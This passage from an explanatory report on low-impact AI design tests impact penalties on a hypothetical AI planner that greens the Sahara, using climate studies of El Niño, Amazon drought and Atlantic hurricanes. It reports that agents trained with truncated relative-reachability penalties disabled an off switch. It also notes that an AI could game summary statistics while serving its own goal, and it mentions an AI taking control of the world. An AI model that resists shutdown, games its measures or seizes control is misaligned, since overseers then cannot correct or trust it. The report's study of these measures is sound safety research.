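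*ENSO model validation using wavelet probability analysis* (Stevenson, Fox-Kemper and colleagues, 2010) presents a method even closer to a deviation measure. The method separates an El Niño record into slow and fast fluctuations, works out the probability distribution for the strength of each, and measures how much the distributions from two records overlap. A small overlap means that El Niño behaves differently in the two records, even if no single year could show the difference.

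### The same average with a narrower range

An example shows which of these comparisons would detect a weaker El Niño. Suppose the index follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.51 °C, and greening the Sahara reduces the standard deviation by 13%, to 0.44 °C, without changing the average. The 0.51 °C and the 13% come from the simulations, but the bell curve and the fixed average are simplifications, so the results below are only illustrative. Real El Niños tend to be larger than La Niñas, and the simulated Pacific drifts towards La Niña in winter.

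A penalty on the difference between the averages is zero, whatever the value of β. But the chance that a year departs from the average by more than 1.5 original standard deviations, or about 0.77 °C, falls from about 13% to 8.5%. For departures of more than two original standard deviations, the chance falls from 4.6% to 2.2%. The proportional change is larger for thresholds further from the average.

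The maximum difference in probability does detect the change, but it has an odd weakness. Suppose the designer divides the index into steps of 0.1 °C and includes one reading per year in the description of the world.

| Toy numbers: years of readings | Largest difference for one exact set of readings | Largest difference for any group of sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 percentage points | 7 percentage points |
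| 10 | about 2.5 in 100 billion | 24 percentage points |
| 100 | practically zero | 67 percentage points |

With more years of readings, the two futures become easier to tell apart, but the penalty in the middle column shrinks toward zero. Any exact sequence of ten readings is extremely improbable with either the desert or the shrubs, so the difference between its two probabilities is tiny. Adding the air pressure in Dhaka makes every exact combination even less probable. With billions of measurements, the planner could change the climate of half the world and receive almost no penalty.

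The formula suits the danger that Armstrong and Levinstein mainly had in mind, an AI that takes control and steers the world into one particular state. That state would have a probability near 1 with the AI and near 0 without it. A green Sahara, by contrast, only shifts the odds and leaves the future about as uncertain as before. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the maximum could also work. The right-hand column uses one such version, the largest difference across groups of futures, such as all those in which the index stays within a narrow band.

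The importance measure depends on which goals the designer includes. Narrowing the range of Pacific temperatures around the same average doesn't change the expected outcome for someone whose welfare rises linearly with temperature, but it does for someone affected only by extremes. If a region loses a billion dollars in every year when the temperature is more than 1.5 of the original standard deviations from average, its expected annual loss falls from about $134 million to $85 million. The designer would also have to put all the goals on a common scale, or one goal with very large numbers would determine the whole penalty.

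Comparing the variances directly would be simpler, and Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest this, along with comparing averages and peaks. They warn that a few summary statistics capture little of the underlying situation. A capable AI might produce a future that matches the baseline on all of them but still serves only its own goal.

### How many years it takes to see the difference

The probabilities in the example assume that the planner knows both standard deviations exactly. In practice it would have to estimate them from simulations of limited length. With n independent years, the standard error of an estimated standard deviation is about 1/√(2n) of its value. The difference between two runs of n years has a standard error of about 1/√n. If the planner wants a 13% difference to equal two standard errors, then

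2/√n = 0.13, so n ≈ 240

The planner therefore needs roughly 240 independent years from each run. With that many, a real difference of 13% would pass the test only about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it. To detect the difference four times out of five, the planner would need about 480 years per run.

Stevenson and colleagues use a different criterion and arrive at similar lengths. In the three models they tested, the statistics of El Niño take at least 250 simulated years to settle to within 90%. For the real Pacific, they estimate that this would take about 240 years of observations, much longer than the modern record.

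The 200-year runs seem more precise than this. Pausata and colleagues report a margin of 5% either way on the pre-industrial standard deviation, whereas the toy formula gives 10% for two standard errors. They use monthly values, which contain more information than one value per year. But they calculate the margin from 100 stretches of 200 years within a single 575-year run. These stretches overlap heavily and so resemble one another, which probably makes the margin look smaller than it is.

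An apparent change in El Niño could be due to chance. *Are historical records sufficient to constrain ENSO simulations?* describes a 2,000-year simulation that held sunlight, land cover and the composition of the air constant. El Niño's behaviour still varied strongly between decades and between centuries. Such variation doesn't require any slow process in the ocean, because events that occur at random will be more frequent in some centuries than in others.

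A planner can reduce the noise by simulating more years. *Estimating Uncertainty in Simulated ENSO Statistics* confirms that the uncertainty falls with the square root of the length of a run or the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many simulated years. The study also finds that an ordinary pre-industrial run gives a fair idea of how many years a comparison will need, so the planner could estimate the computation required before simulating any planting. It couldn't use a thousand runs of one year each, though, because the ocean needs time to respond to the planting.

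### When an effect is too small to notice

Armstrong and Levinstein also consider whether an undetectable effect must be small. They imagine someone who lived in nineteenth-century London but left no surviving record. They argue that if nobody today can tell whether this person existed, the person very probably had a low impact.

Their formal version uses an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power. The reasoner receives randomly chosen pieces of information about the world some time after the AI's activation, perhaps 50 years. The measure is the share of all the information that the reasoner needs before it expects to reach odds of ten to one for or against the AI having been activated. That share is small when the impact is large, so a designer would have to invert it before using it as a penalty.

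A planner that greened the Sahara would fail this test at once, because one satellite photograph would show the change. The effect on El Niño is a better test of the principle. In the toy example, it typically takes about 130 independent years of index readings to reach odds of ten to one. Over 50 years, the expected number of years with large departures is 6.7 if the Sahara stays a desert and 4.2 if it turns green. Chance alone moves either count by about two, so someone who lived through those 50 years could not reliably tell from the Pacific whether the planting had changed anything.

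The effect could still be enormous. The National's *Supersized El Nino to last until March* (2026) reports a World Meteorological Organization (WMO) warning that the present El Niño could push 49 million people into acute food insecurity. Preventing or causing one event of that size in half a century would matter greatly, but no statistical test on the index would detect the change.

This objection only partly applies to the ideal reasoner, which has every trace of the climate to work with and could detect the change long before people did. But nobody can build that reasoner, and a practical version would have to rely on limited data, which makes it hard to detect changes in anything that varies a lot by itself. A penalty should therefore depend on how the planner expects the probabilities to change, even if later observations could never confirm it.

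The planner also can't treat every simulated difference as an effect of the plan. If it compared 1,000 unrelated quantities that the plan didn't affect, about 45 would differ by more than two standard errors by chance. A penalty based on the largest difference would then make even building a bus shelter look harmful. But if the planner ignored every difference that wasn't statistically significant, it would miss the weaker El Niño in short runs. Simulating more years reduces both errors. Until then, the planner could use its best estimate together with the uncertainty.

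### Exempting the rain

All these measures penalise the extra rain in North Africa as well as the change in the Pacific. To let an AI do something useful, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest comparing the two worlds assuming the task succeeded in both. In their example, an AI gives stock-market advice, and its owners announce a year later that the advice was good. The penalty compares the world where the AI's advice made them rich with a world where a random tip did. The AI can then make its owners rich without a penalty, as long as it changes little else.

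For the planner, the announcement might be that North African rainfall has reached its target. But without an AI, that rain would presumably also come from a stronger monsoon, which would warm the Atlantic and weaken El Niño. El Niño would then be weaker both with and without the AI, so the comparison would not count the change as an impact. The condition would exempt the rain and whatever normally accompanies it.

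That may be acceptable if no plan can deliver the rain and leave the Pacific alone, but the penalty would give the governments no warning about El Niño. The method also works only if success without the AI is reasonably likely. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, the chance is one in a thousand, because the best of a thousand stocks has to be picked at random. The Sahara seems much less likely than that to turn green by itself within a few decades, so the planner would have to base the comparison on very strange worlds.

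### Whether a weaker El Niño is a harm

This report has so far counted the weaker El Niño as a side effect because nobody asked for it, but many people would welcome it. WMO's *Record-breaking El Niño set to continue until at least March 2027* (2026) links the current El Niño to floods and droughts that are damaging economies, infrastructure and supply chains, and reports that governments have declared states of emergency.

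Lindner and colleagues use the example of a chemical plant to explain why a measure of size alone handles such cases badly. An AI runs the plant and earns reward for production. Its penalty is the mass of waste the plant releases, compared with an idle plant. Some reactions release harmless substances such as oxygen, while others release poisons. The AI therefore prefers a reaction that makes a small amount of poison to one that makes a large amount of oxygen. Changing the strength of the penalty doesn't help, because a strong penalty leads the AI to shut the plant down and a weak one still leaves the risk of poison.

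The planner could make the same mistake with El Niño. Suppose it can plant the desert in two ways that bring the same rain, but one weakens El Niño by 13% and the other strengthens it by 8%.

| Toy numbers | Chance of a large departure in a year | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No planting | 13.4% | 0 |
| Layout that weakens El Niño | 8.5% | 4.9 percentage points |
| Layout that strengthens El Niño | 16.5% | 3.1 percentage points |

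If the penalty is the size of the change, the planner chooses the layout that makes large departures more common. This holds for every β above zero, because the two layouts earn the same reward.

A designer could try to fix this by telling the planner that a weaker El Niño is good, which is probably true on the whole but not everywhere. *Climate impacts of the El Niño–Southern Oscillation in Africa* (Cai, Reason and colleagues, 2025) finds that the effects on the continent's rainfall vary strongly with the region, the season and the individual event. The same El Niño can bring drought to one place and useful rain to another, so some farmers would be worse off with fewer strong El Niños.

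The effects on sea life also appear mixed. Stewart and colleagues dated more than 900 cold-water corals from the deep slopes around the Galápagos Islands. Only one dates from between roughly 5,000 and 3,500 years ago, though corals were common there before and afterwards. They estimate that such a gap had less than a one in a thousand chance of arising randomly. El Niño was unusually weak at the time, and the Pacific stayed close to La Niña conditions. More nutrients would then have reached the surface and fed more plankton. As the plankton's remains sank and decayed, they would have used up oxygen at the depths where the corals lived.

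The corals were still there while the Sahara was green and disappeared around the time it dried out, so their loss is not evidence against a green Sahara as such. The lasting La Niña conditions may also have contributed more to that loss than the smaller El Niño swings did. Stewart and colleagues report that stronger El Niño swings generally increase stress on shallow-water corals. A weaker El Niño might therefore help reefs near the surface and harm those a few hundred metres below.

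The value of a weaker El Niño also depends on what would happen without the planting. University of Hawai‘i at Mānoa's *Climate whiplash effects due to rapidly intensifying El Niño cycles* describes simulations in which global warming makes El Niño much stronger and more regular within the next few decades. As a toy example, suppose warming raises the standard deviation by 15% and the planting lowers it by 13%. The two effects almost cancel, so El Niño stays about as strong as it is today. The planner has changed almost nothing in the Pacific relative to the starting state but a great deal relative to inaction, so a penalty measured against inaction discourages it from keeping El Niño at the strength people are used to.

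A neutral penalty still has some advantages. Farmers, fishing fleets and water authorities have planned around El Niño's current behaviour, and a change that looks mild on average may disrupt some of those plans. If the planner were rewarded for weakening El Niño, it would have an incentive to weaken it further than anyone wanted. The designer could avoid that by penalising harms without rewarding benefits, but the planner would still need criteria for which changes count as harmful. Lindner and colleagues regard the choice of such values as an open problem.

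They also suggest using a high penalty as a sign that the AI should ask its designer for guidance. A neutral measure suits this purpose better, since it only has to detect that the odds of a strong El Niño have changed. The planner would report the new odds before it planted anything, and people could then decide whether they wanted the change.

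## Amazon drought from Saharan solar farms: the relative reachability measure

People might welcome a weaker El Niño, so a measure that penalises every change in the odds can steer the planner away from a change people want. Relative reachability penalises an agent only for losing options, meaning states of the world that the agent could have brought about from the baseline but now can't, or can reach only more slowly. It penalises the death of a rainforest that can't grow back, but it penalises extra rain in the desert only if that rain makes other states harder to reach.

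A good test case is a planner that covers part of the Sahara with solar panels instead of shrubs. Like shrubs, the panels are darker than sand, so in simulations they bring rain. They also give the governments electricity. In the same simulations, the Amazon dries and some of its forest declines.

### Rain in the Sahara, drought in the Amazon

In *Impacts of large-scale Sahara solar farms on global climate, vegetation cover*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) simulated solar panels covering 20% or 50% of the Sahara. They used EC-Earth 3, a model from the same family as the one Pausata and colleagues used for their El Niño simulations. It couples the atmosphere, ocean and sea ice to vegetation that responds to the climate. They kept carbon dioxide and land use at 1990 values, which makes these simulations closer to the planner's situation than most Green Sahara simulations.

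| Share of the Sahara under panels | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Local warming | 1.5 °C | 2.5 °C |
| Extra local rain per day | 0.1 mm | 0.4 mm |
| Global warming | 0.16 °C | 0.39 °C |
| Power generated | 91.2 terawatts | 218.1 terawatts |
| Power if new plants shade the panels as much as possible | 86.3 terawatts | 188.9 terawatts |

The larger farm has two and a half times as many panels but brings four times as much extra rain. Lu and Smith explain in *Solar panels in Sahara could boost renewable energy* why the farms increase rain. A panel converts only about 15% of the sunlight it receives into electricity, and most of the rest becomes heat. The hot land lowers the air pressure above it, and moist air rises and its water falls as rain. Plants then add to the rain through the same feedback as in a green Sahara.

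The extra heat also changes atmospheric circulation worldwide. The tropical rain belt moves north, and less moisture from the ocean reaches the Amazon. Lu and Smith report that the Amazon loses roughly as much rain as the Sahara gains. If they mean the same depth of rain, that is about 37 millimetres a year with 20% coverage and 146 millimetres with 50%. The Amazon gets a little over 2,000 millimetres a year, so these would be losses of very roughly 2% and 7%. Even a 2% annual loss could mean drought, because the percentage loss could be much larger in the dry season, when trees have the least water to spare.

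The model also leaves out dust. Wind carries Saharan dust across the Atlantic, supplying nutrients to the ocean and the Amazon. A greener desert would emit less of it, so Lu and Smith think the real effects could be larger than the simulated ones.

### How far the studies agree

The local benefits were already known. Li and colleagues found in *Climate model shows large-scale wind and solar farms in the Sahara* (2018) that such farms would more than double rainfall, especially in the Sahel. For wind farms, the feedback from new vegetation accounted for about 80% of the increase. The desert also became wetter and greener in Lu and colleagues' simulations, but their paper, *Impacts of Large-Scale Sahara Solar Farms on Global Climate and Vegetation Cover* (2021), warns that the distant effects could offset those gains.

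Studies of the ancient Sahara also link a greener Sahara to a drier South America. Strong northern summer sun 6,000 years ago weakened the South American monsoon, and adding a green Sahara dries the continent further in the four models used in *On the Remote Impacts of Mid-Holocene Saharan Vegetation on South American Hydroclimate*. In *Speleothems of South American and Asian Monsoons influenced by a green Sahara*, Tabor, Otto-Bliesner and Liu (2020) compared a model with cave deposits, whose oxygen isotopes record past rain. The model matched the South American deposits better with a vegetated Sahara than without one.

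So the studies agree that a darker, wetter Sahara reduces rain in South America. But they overlap, as the El Niño comparisons did. The four-model comparison by Tiwari, Ramos and colleagues, *Influence of the Mid-Holocene Green Sahara on South American Climate*, includes EC-Earth, and Tabor is also one of its authors. The simulations of the ancient Sahara also can't be used to estimate how much solar panels would reduce that rain today.

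Long, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale photovoltaic solar farms in the Sahara affect solar power generation potential*, studied how simulated Saharan farms affect clouds. The farms reduced the sunlight available for solar power in southern Europe, India and eastern Australia, among other places, and increased it in Central and South America, with changes of up to about 5% in some seasons. Clearer skies over South America are consistent with less rain there.

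A more serious doubt concerns how the Saharan studies represented the panels. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simulating the impacts of utility-scale photovoltaic installations* that the studies did this by changing the reflectivity of the ground. The modellers set the reflectivity to the sum of the share of sunlight that a panel reflects and the share that it converts to electricity, because neither heats the desert. The results therefore depend strongly on the assumed panel efficiency.

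A toy calculation shows how much. The patch of sand in the earlier example received 250 watts per square metre and absorbed 175. A panel that reflects 10% and converts 15% leaves 187.5 watts as heat, so it warms the desert. At 25% efficiency it leaves 162.5 watts, less than the sand absorbed. The break-even point is 20%, and many panels now on sale exceed that in standard tests. In *Simulating Climate Responses to Large-Scale Photovoltaic Deployment with PlaSim*, Samanta and Rehfeld (2026) found the same reversal when they simulated panels on land all over the world. Inefficient panels warmed the surface and very efficient ones cooled it.

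However, the panels' effect on temperature depends on more than their reflectivity. Chen and colleagues built a model that calculates the temperature of the panels and the ground separately, and ran it for north-western China. In summer, the panels cooled the surface by 0.9 °C during the day but warmed the air just above by 1.8 °C. Measurements at real solar farms also show warmer air by day. The model covers only part of Asia and takes sea temperatures as given, so it can't be used to determine what happens in Brazil. For now, an Amazon drought is a plausible prediction if the panels are inefficient, but we don't know whether efficient panels would cause one.

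The planner may not need to risk a drought. The world uses about 18.4 terawatts, and if output scales with area, the figures in the table imply that panels on 4% of the Sahara would supply it. Lu and Smith report that in the 2018 model the feedback between rain and plants starts when panels cover about 20%. A much smaller farm might therefore cause little drought, though it would also bring little of the rain the governments asked for. The rest of this section supposes that the large farm does destroy the forest, and works out how relative reachability would measure that loss.

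### What the agent can still reach

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ^N]

A policy π is a rule by which the agent chooses its actions, and N is the number of steps that policy takes to get from x to y. E is the average over random outcomes, and the maximum is taken over all policies. The discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1. R is 0 if the agent can never get to y and 1 if it is already there.

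When γ = 1, the number of steps doesn't affect R, which is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching y. When γ = 0.99 and each step is one year, a forest that the agent could restore in 100 years has a reachability of about 0.37.

The simplest penalty built on reachability is unreachability, 1 − R(x; b), which measures how hard it is to get from the present state x back to the baseline b. Krakovna and colleagues tested it on a small puzzle called the Box environment, in which a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The agent can take the shortest route by pushing the box down into a corner, where it stays for good, or a slightly longer route by pushing it to the right, where it can still be moved.

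Unreachability gives both routes the maximum penalty of 1. Even if the agent pushes the box right and later pushes it back, the agent ends up on the other side of the box, so the exact starting arrangement never returns. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one per move, so it takes the short route and traps the box.

In a chaotic atmosphere the exact baseline weather never returns either, so building a bus shelter and destroying the Amazon would both score 1.

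Relative reachability looks at every state instead of just the baseline:

d(x, b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

S is the set of all possible states, and |S| is the number of them. For each state s in S, the formula compares how reachable s was from the baseline with how reachable it is from the current state, then averages the losses. A box in the corner rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else. A box on the right rules out fewer states, so that route gets a smaller penalty.

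Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with each penalty for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. On a scale where 0 is the trapped box and 1 is the safe route, unreachability scored 0 with every baseline they tried, and relative reachability scored close to 1. For each penalty they tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that did best on a score hidden from the agent. At least one of these values worked for relative reachability, but none worked for unreachability. A designer working on the Sahara would have no such score to use in choosing β.

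### Truncation and discounting

The max(…, 0) in the formula truncates each difference, so a state that becomes easier to reach counts as zero and can't offset one that becomes harder to reach. This is useful here because the solar farm reduces rain in one place and increases it by about as much in another. Krakovna and colleagues contrast their measure with empowerment, which measures how much control an agent has over its surroundings. If an agent swaps one option for another, its empowerment can stay the same. A planner that turned the Amazon to scrub and the Sahara to savannah might therefore look harmless when measured by empowerment, but relative reachability would still penalize it for the loss of the Amazon.

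Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability in an environment with an off switch that the agent could disable. With the inaction baseline, agents trained with the truncated versions, which penalise only losses, disabled the switch. Agents penalised for gains as well as losses left it alone, but penalising gains also discourages improvements, and it would penalise the planner for making new farmland possible.

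The choice of γ matters even more for a forest. With γ = 1, the measure ignores anything the agent could reverse, however slowly. For a single region that the agent can ruin in one year and restore in 100, the penalty for ruining it is 0 with γ = 1 and about 0.32 with γ = 0.99. If the agent could never restore it, the penalty would be 0.5 with either value. Lu and colleagues didn't simulate removing the panels, so their results don't show whether the Amazon would recover.

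Reachability also depends on what the planner could do, even if it never does it, so a planner able to replant a rainforest would be penalized less for destroying one. The measure also ignores how much reward the planner would lose by repairing the damage. To bring the rain back, it might have to dismantle the solar farm and give up nearly all its reward, which it would have no reason to do. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest adding a term for such losses.

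### A dune counts as much as the Amazon

To see how the measure adds up several losses, divide the world into n regions, each either healthy or degraded beyond recovery, and suppose the agent can degrade any of them. There are 2^n possible states. If every region is healthy in the baseline, all of those states are reachable from it. Once the agent has degraded k regions, it can reach only the 2^(n−k) states in which those regions stay degraded. With γ = 1, each state it has lost counts as 1, so

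d = (2^n − 2^(n−k)) / 2^n = 1 − 2^(−k)

| Toy numbers: regions lost | Penalty | Added by the latest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0.984 | 0.016 |

The relative reachability formula has no term for distance, as a designer worried about teleconnections would want. If the planner's world model predicts that the Amazon will die, that loss counts as much as an equal loss near the solar farms.

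The measure doesn't account for a region's size either. A field of dunes with an unusual lizard and the whole Amazon each count as one region. If the planner has already ruined five small patches of desert, losing the Amazon adds only about 0.016 to the measure. With β = 10, that is a penalty of 0.16 points, compared with 5 points for the first patch of desert. The planner would therefore reject a project worth 3 points if it ruined the first patch, but later accept a project of the same value that destroyed the rainforest.

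Earlier damage lowers the penalty even if other people caused it. If they have already degraded m regions, the baseline includes those losses, and the penalty for degrading k more is 2^(−m) × (1 − 2^(−k)). If logging and overgrazing have already degraded five regions, the penalty for degrading the Amazon is 0.016, even if it is the first region the planner harms.

The penalty shrinks like this because each healthy region doubles the number of reachable states, and each loss halves the number that remain. A designer could use −log₂(1 − d), which equals k when the baseline is intact, so that every loss adds the same penalty, but losing the Amazon would still add no more than losing a dune field.

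Describing the Amazon in more detail helps only if the forest is lost first. If it is split into ten parts that the agent can degrade separately, losing all ten before anything else carries a penalty of 0.999. If five dune fields have already been lost, losing the forest adds at most 0.031, however many parts it has.

### Leaving the Amazon off the list

If the description of the world leaves out the Amazon, losing the forest doesn't by itself add anything to the penalty, even if the planner's climate model forecasts the drought perfectly. Every state in S then describes only other regions, and the death of the forest alone makes none of them harder to reach. Some of the loss could still affect the penalty indirectly, for instance if the description included river levels in Brazil.

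A designer who took the list of variables from the main results of the 2018 study would have included temperature, rain and vegetation in the Sahara and the Sahel, where rain and vegetation improve. The designer would have added the Amazon and tropical cyclones after the 2021 study, and solar power in India and Australia after the study by Long and colleagues, and nobody knows which variables the next study would add.

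Listing every state isn't practical. Thirty regions with two possible conditions each give over a billion states, and relative reachability compares every state with every other, which makes more than a billion billion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact version is unworkable for anything more complex than a gridworld.

### Representative states and weights

One remedy they suggest is to calculate the penalty over a set of representative states. Suppose the designer picks 1,000 states at random. After five losses, about 31 of them remain reachable, and about 16 of those have a healthy Amazon, so losing the Amazon still adds about 0.016 to the penalty. After ten losses, only about one state remains reachable, and the next loss will often add nothing.

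Picking the states by hand could work better, but if the designer chooses 100 attractive futures that all happen to include an intact dune field, ruining that field puts all 100 out of reach. The penalty is then at its maximum, so drought in the Amazon adds nothing to it. To avoid this, the designer would have to know which details people would give up and include futures without them. Krakovna and colleagues also mention that an agent could find distinct states for itself by learning how to reach them. It is hard to imagine how a planner that can't practise on the climate would do this, and the states would differ only in the features included in the planner's description of the world.

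Their other remedy is to give each state a weight, since people care much more about being able to reach some states than others. This does little in the region example. Suppose people care only about the Amazon, so the designer divides all the weight equally among the states in which it is healthy. With five dune fields and the Amazon, there are 32 such states. Losing the five dune fields makes 31 of them unreachable, because each has at least one field intact. Losing the Amazon then adds 1/32, or 0.031, which is only twice as much as before.

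The problem is that a state describes the whole world, so a world with a healthy Amazon and a ruined dune field is a different state from one with both intact, even if nobody minds the difference. Krakovna and colleagues also give a more general formula, which adds up losses over any "sources of value". These don't have to be complete states. One could be the condition that the Amazon is healthy, whatever has happened elsewhere. Attainable utility preservation uses the same formula with reward functions as the sources.

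| Toy numbers | Cost of the first dune field | Cost of the Amazon after five dune fields |
|---|---|---|
| All states weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.016 |
| Weight only on states with a healthy Amazon | 0.5 | 0.031 |
| One source per region, with weights of 0.01 for each dune field and 0.95 for the Amazon | 0.01 | 0.95 |

The bottom row gives sensible results, but somebody had to choose the value 0.95. Physical size would be a poor guide, because the Sahara is larger than the Amazon rainforest. Naiff and Goel repeat a more extreme example, in which an AI's actions tilt the balance of the Earth very slightly and so shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass moved, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison.

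Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback. People giving feedback wouldn't need to know that solar panels in Africa can dry out Brazil, since the world model is supposed to supply that link. They would only need to say how much the Amazon matters to them. If asked what they wanted to keep, most would probably mention the Amazon, but far fewer would mention how sunny it is in eastern Australia.

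## Atlantic hurricanes: what a penalty does when climate models disagree

A designer could easily learn a weight for hurricanes, because most people would say that they care about them. But the weight only helps if the planner can predict how its planting would affect the storms, and climate models differ even on the direction of the effect. In some simulations a green Sahara brings more storms to the Atlantic, and in others it almost eliminates them.

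The planner calculates the penalty inside its own world model, so if that model is wrong about hurricanes, the penalty is wrong too and can't correct the error.

### More storms or almost none

*Tropical cyclone activity enhanced by Sahara greening and reduced dust emissions* (Pausata, Emanuel and colleagues, 2017) looked for tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes, in EC-Earth simulations of the mid-Holocene. The model's grid boxes are about 125 kilometres across, too large to represent a hurricane, so the researchers passed the simulated winds, temperatures and humidity to a separate hurricane model. This second model scattered weak whirls of wind at random over the oceans, moved them along with the large-scale winds and calculated which ones grew into storms.

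With shrubs and less dust, storms became more common in the North Atlantic, especially in the Caribbean and the south-eastern United States. The shrubs changed storms worldwide, while the reduction in dust affected them only in the Atlantic, where cleaner air lets more sunlight warm the sea. Wind shear, the difference between the winds at low and high altitude, also fell over the Caribbean. Strong shear weakens a young storm by letting in cool, dry air.

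Dandoy, Pausata and colleagues (2021), in *Atlantic hurricane response to Saharan greening and reduced dust emissions*, used the same global simulations to drive a regional model of the Atlantic with grid boxes of about 12 kilometres. This model can form its own storms, and an algorithm tracked those that had a warm core and strong winds and lasted at least 36 hours. The model produced an average of 5.5 such storms a year in the pre-industrial climate, about 6 with Earth's orbit of 6,000 years ago, and 7 with that orbit, Saharan shrubs and less dust.

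Dandoy and colleagues report the increase from 5.5 to 7 as 27%, but part of that comes from the orbit, which the planner can't change. The increase from 6 to 7 is about 17%. If storms occur independently, this is only about 1.5 standard errors for 30-year runs, so chance could explain some of it. A simple count also wouldn't show that the average storm lasted 283 hours instead of 199, or that almost twice as many storms formed in November as in the pre-industrial run.

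Ou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Green Sahara may have Diminished Atlantic Tropical Cyclones*, report nearly the opposite. In their high-resolution global atmospheric model, greening the Sahara cut the number of North Atlantic storms to almost zero and had little effect in other oceans. They attribute the drop to stronger wind shear off West Africa and drier air near the surface of the western tropical Atlantic. The result seems to have appeared only in a conference abstract so far, which leaves out much of the method.

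| | Pausata and colleagues | Dandoy and colleagues | Ou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid boxes | About 125 km | About 12 km | "High-resolution", size not given |
| Sea temperatures | Calculated by the coupled model | Taken from that coupled model | Source not given |
| Storms | Started at random in a separate model | Formed and tracked in the regional model | Method not given |
| North Atlantic storms | More | 27% more, including the orbit's effect | Almost none |

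Two of the three studies rely on the same EC-Earth runs, so they aren't independent. If the planner weighted each study equally, it would put the probability of more storms at two in three. Weighting each global model equally would give one in two.

### Where the simulations part ways

Both studies find stronger wind shear near Africa, on the eastern side of the region where most Atlantic hurricanes form. In the model used by Dandoy and colleagues, better conditions further west more than offset the stronger shear. In the simulations by Ou and colleagues, the air further west is drier, so nothing offsets it. Much of the disagreement over the totals is therefore about the western tropical Atlantic.

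Sea temperatures may explain part of the disagreement. Dandoy and colleagues attribute some of the extra storm activity in their simulations to water about 1.5 °C warmer, mainly because there is less dust. If Ou and colleagues gave their atmospheric model sea temperatures from a world with a dusty desert, the cleaner air couldn't have warmed the water, and their model would lack one of the main causes of extra storms. If they took the temperatures from a coupled simulation of a green Sahara, this explanation fails.

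The results showing more storms have problems too. Dandoy and colleagues report that EC-Earth makes the North Atlantic about 5 °C too cold, and their pre-industrial run has roughly half as many storms as the Atlantic has today. Pausata and colleagues found so few storms in the North Atlantic that they multiplied the figures there by ten to make the pattern visible. EC-Earth's dust also absorbs too much sunlight, so the simulations may overstate the effect of removing it.

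Pausata and colleagues assume that the cold bias doesn't much affect the relative change in storms. Even if they're right, the bias could make a penalty based on the number of storms much too small. Suppose, for example, that the planting really raises the number from 10 a year to 12, but the model always produces a tenth of the real number. The model's count goes from 1 to 1.2, so the planner is penalized for 0.2 extra storms instead of 2. A penalty based on the percentage change would still be correct, because the increase is 20% either way.

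Another possible weakness, starting storms at random, probably doesn't explain the disagreement, though it may put storms in the wrong places. Many real hurricanes grow from waves in the winds over Africa, and a green Sahara alters those waves. Dandoy and colleagues found that the waves weakened by 80% between July and September, but the number of storms did not consistently change with them.

### What the sediments can settle

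Hurricanes wash sand and broken shells into deeper or calmer water, where the sediment forms layers that researchers can date and count. Both sides say these records support them.

Pausata and colleagues cite a record from Vieques, an island in Puerto Rico, where intense hurricanes were more common when the West African monsoon was strong. They were especially frequent between 2,500 and 1,000 years ago. *The intertropical convergence zone modulates intense hurricane strikes* reports a peak in the northern Bahamas at the same time, when the tropical rain belt seems to have been further north. These records support a link between the rain belt and hurricanes, but the Sahara had long been a desert again by then, so they do not show what happened when it was green. Pausata and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is too sparse to confirm their simulations.

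Records that go back further suggest fewer storms, at least locally. Toomey, Curry and colleagues found that storms near the Great Bahama Bank were infrequent before 4,400 years ago, apart from short active periods (*Reconstructing 7000 years of North Atlantic hurricane variability using deep-sea sediment cores*, 2013). They had expected the strong monsoon and weak El Niño of that time to favour hurricanes. Schmitt, Gischler and colleagues counted storm layers in a flooded sinkhole off Belize (*An annually resolved 5700-year storm archive reveals drivers of Caribbean cyclone frequency*, 2025). They found about 7 per century between 5,700 and 4,000 years ago, then a rise from about 9 to 14 per century over the next three millennia.

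This could mean there were fewer storms or that the storms went elsewhere. Schmitt and colleagues favour the second explanation, because the long-term increase also appears at Vieques but not at sites further north in Florida and the Bahamas. Toomey and colleagues also suggest that storms may have formed and travelled further north, but they think the stronger summer sun may have weakened hurricanes too. Simulations by Dandoy and colleagues shift storm tracks northward but also produce more storms in parts of the Caribbean.

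The Belize record doesn't fit a near-total absence of storms very well either. Its seven layers per century are about a third of the rate since 1950. However, the reliable part of the record overlaps with only the last several centuries of the green period, so the earlier centuries could have been quieter. For now, the sediments don't give the planner a good reason to discard either forecast.

### Errors in the equations

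An ensemble helps with the uncertainty in the data-centre example, which came from the starting weather, but not with structural model error, where the model's equations are wrong or leave something out. *Modulation of mid-Holocene northern African rainfall* gives a Saharan example. Earlier simulations of reduced dust included its direct effect on radiation but not its effect on clouds, so every run of those models left out the same effect.

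Suppose a model overstates the change in storms by 50 percentage points, and chance shifts each run's result by about 20 points. Averaging 100 runs cuts the chance error to about 2 points but leaves the 50-point error, so a planner that judged its forecast by how closely the runs agreed would be overconfident.

*An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2018) discusses the forecasts for Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Between ten and seven days before landfall, the European weather centre's ensemble predicted very accurately that Sandy would hit New York, while the American ensemble predicted that the storm would head out to sea. For anyone deciding whether New York should prepare, the difference between the models mattered more than uncertainty about the starting conditions.

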